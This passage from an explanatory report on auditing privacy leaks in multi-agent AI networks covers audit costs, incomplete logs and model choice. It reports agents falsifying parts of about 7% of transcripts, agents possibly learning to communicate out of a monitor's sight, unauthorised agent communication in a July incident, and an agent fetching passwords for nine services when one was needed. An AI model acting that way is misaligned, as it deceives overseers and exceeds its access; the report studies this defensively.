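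In an open network, no platform operator sits between the participants, so nobody can draw the full graph. Methods for combining partial views from volunteers are at an early stage. Reid and colleagues advise an organisation to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile. For privacy, this means limiting what the organisation's own agents hold and can send, since it can't find out where a disclosure goes next.

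An organisation can go from controlling every agent in a network to controlling only some of them without noticing. Suppose a company builds a service agent for human customers and tests it as a system it fully controls. If a customer then sends an AI assistant to ask the questions, the network gains an agent the company does not govern, along with everyone that agent reports to. The company's own software has not changed, so retesting only after updates would miss this.

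### Cost and incomplete records

A full assessment takes many runs and a lot of computation. Reid and colleagues note that the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so testers have to repeat each run. Testers also have to repeat the 300 or so clean runs needed to rule out a 1% leak rate on a route whenever the model changes. A model auditing 300 runs would have to read about 84 million tokens, based on the average per run for the bare graph in *EAIR*.

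Investigating a real incident can cost far more. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the events of July and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. They had so much data that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Many companies do not need to go this far yet. The businesses that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents across different functions, and their customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time. But when one of those agents handed a customer to the next, it usually passed on the entire context. Reid and colleagues see this as a way to prevent misunderstandings, but it is a privacy weakness because the next agent receives everything the customer told the last one. A company with two agents and one handoff could check for this in an afternoon, without the more elaborate steps.

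Logs are also less complete than the procedure requires. Ma and colleagues ran their auditor on 100 records from seven systems built by other developers, and every record contained at least one step that did not name a recipient. Without the recipient, an analyst cannot place the link on the graph. Guessing recipients from the order of events would produce links that never existed, so they left these recipients unknown.

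Agents may also interfere with the records. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, though always on a small scale. The researchers' data also lacked a small fraction of the relevant messages, some of which had passed through other boards. An operator should therefore record traffic at a point that the agents can't edit, and treat an agent's own account of what it sent as weaker evidence.

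### When the monitor becomes a leak

A record of every message is likely to be the most complete collection of private information in the system. In one of the external records in *EAIR*, an agent asked for access to one service, and a colleague looked up the passwords for nine. A later step obtained the proper credential but did not remove the passwords. Anyone who read that record to investigate the mistake could also read the passwords.

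Markers reduce this problem during testing by letting testers search for leaks without using anyone's real data. Once real people use the system, the operator could keep provenance records and delete the message text after a short time. It is not clear how many leaks such records would miss. The bare graph in *EAIR* left out message summaries, but the auditor could still read the original messages, so the perfect score does not show that an auditor can work without the originals.

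Monitoring can also change how agents behave. Reid and colleagues warn that if developers train agents on the monitor's scores, the agents may learn to communicate in ways that the monitor does not detect. They recommend keeping those scores out of training, although this means developers cannot use the recorded leaks as training examples of what an agent should not do.

### Will better models solve the problem?

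A developer might reasonably prefer to spend the money on a better model. Leak rates have differed more between models than between network shapes, and at least one recent model refused every request for its secret in a test of peer pressure. If agents always checked who is allowed to have an item before sending it, most ordinary cases of information going to the wrong recipient would stop.

The results in *EAIR* suggest that developers should not wait for this. All ten models disclosed restricted information in the two-step workflow. No model was safest in all five workflows, and models that did well in one did not reliably do well in another (average rank correlation 0.36). A developer who chose a model for its record on disclosures could get one that handles approvals badly.

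Changing the handoff worked better. When Ma and colleagues included the user's permissions in each request, the specialist's restricted information did not reach the user in any of 20 new runs, and every run still produced an answer. This is limited evidence because all the runs used one model, and 20 runs without a leak are compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 14%. The paper lists this result beside 10 failures in 20 earlier runs, but the researchers had chosen those runs to include 10 failures, so the two figures don't show how much the change reduced leaks. A better model might have asked about the user's permissions without the change, but with it, the specialist receives them without having to ask.

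Greater ability may also create a different kind of leak. A highly capable research model was behind most of the July incident, and less capable agents might not have found a way to communicate. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work together. Huang and colleagues argue that more capable agents can exploit one another more effectively, although their experiments mostly concern markets and group decisions.

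If models improve in both respects, agents will carelessly forward information along known links less often, but they will get better at finding links that nobody planned. Red-teaming each agent on the drawn links would then find fewer problems, and operators would have more reason to focus on comparing the drawing with recorded traffic.
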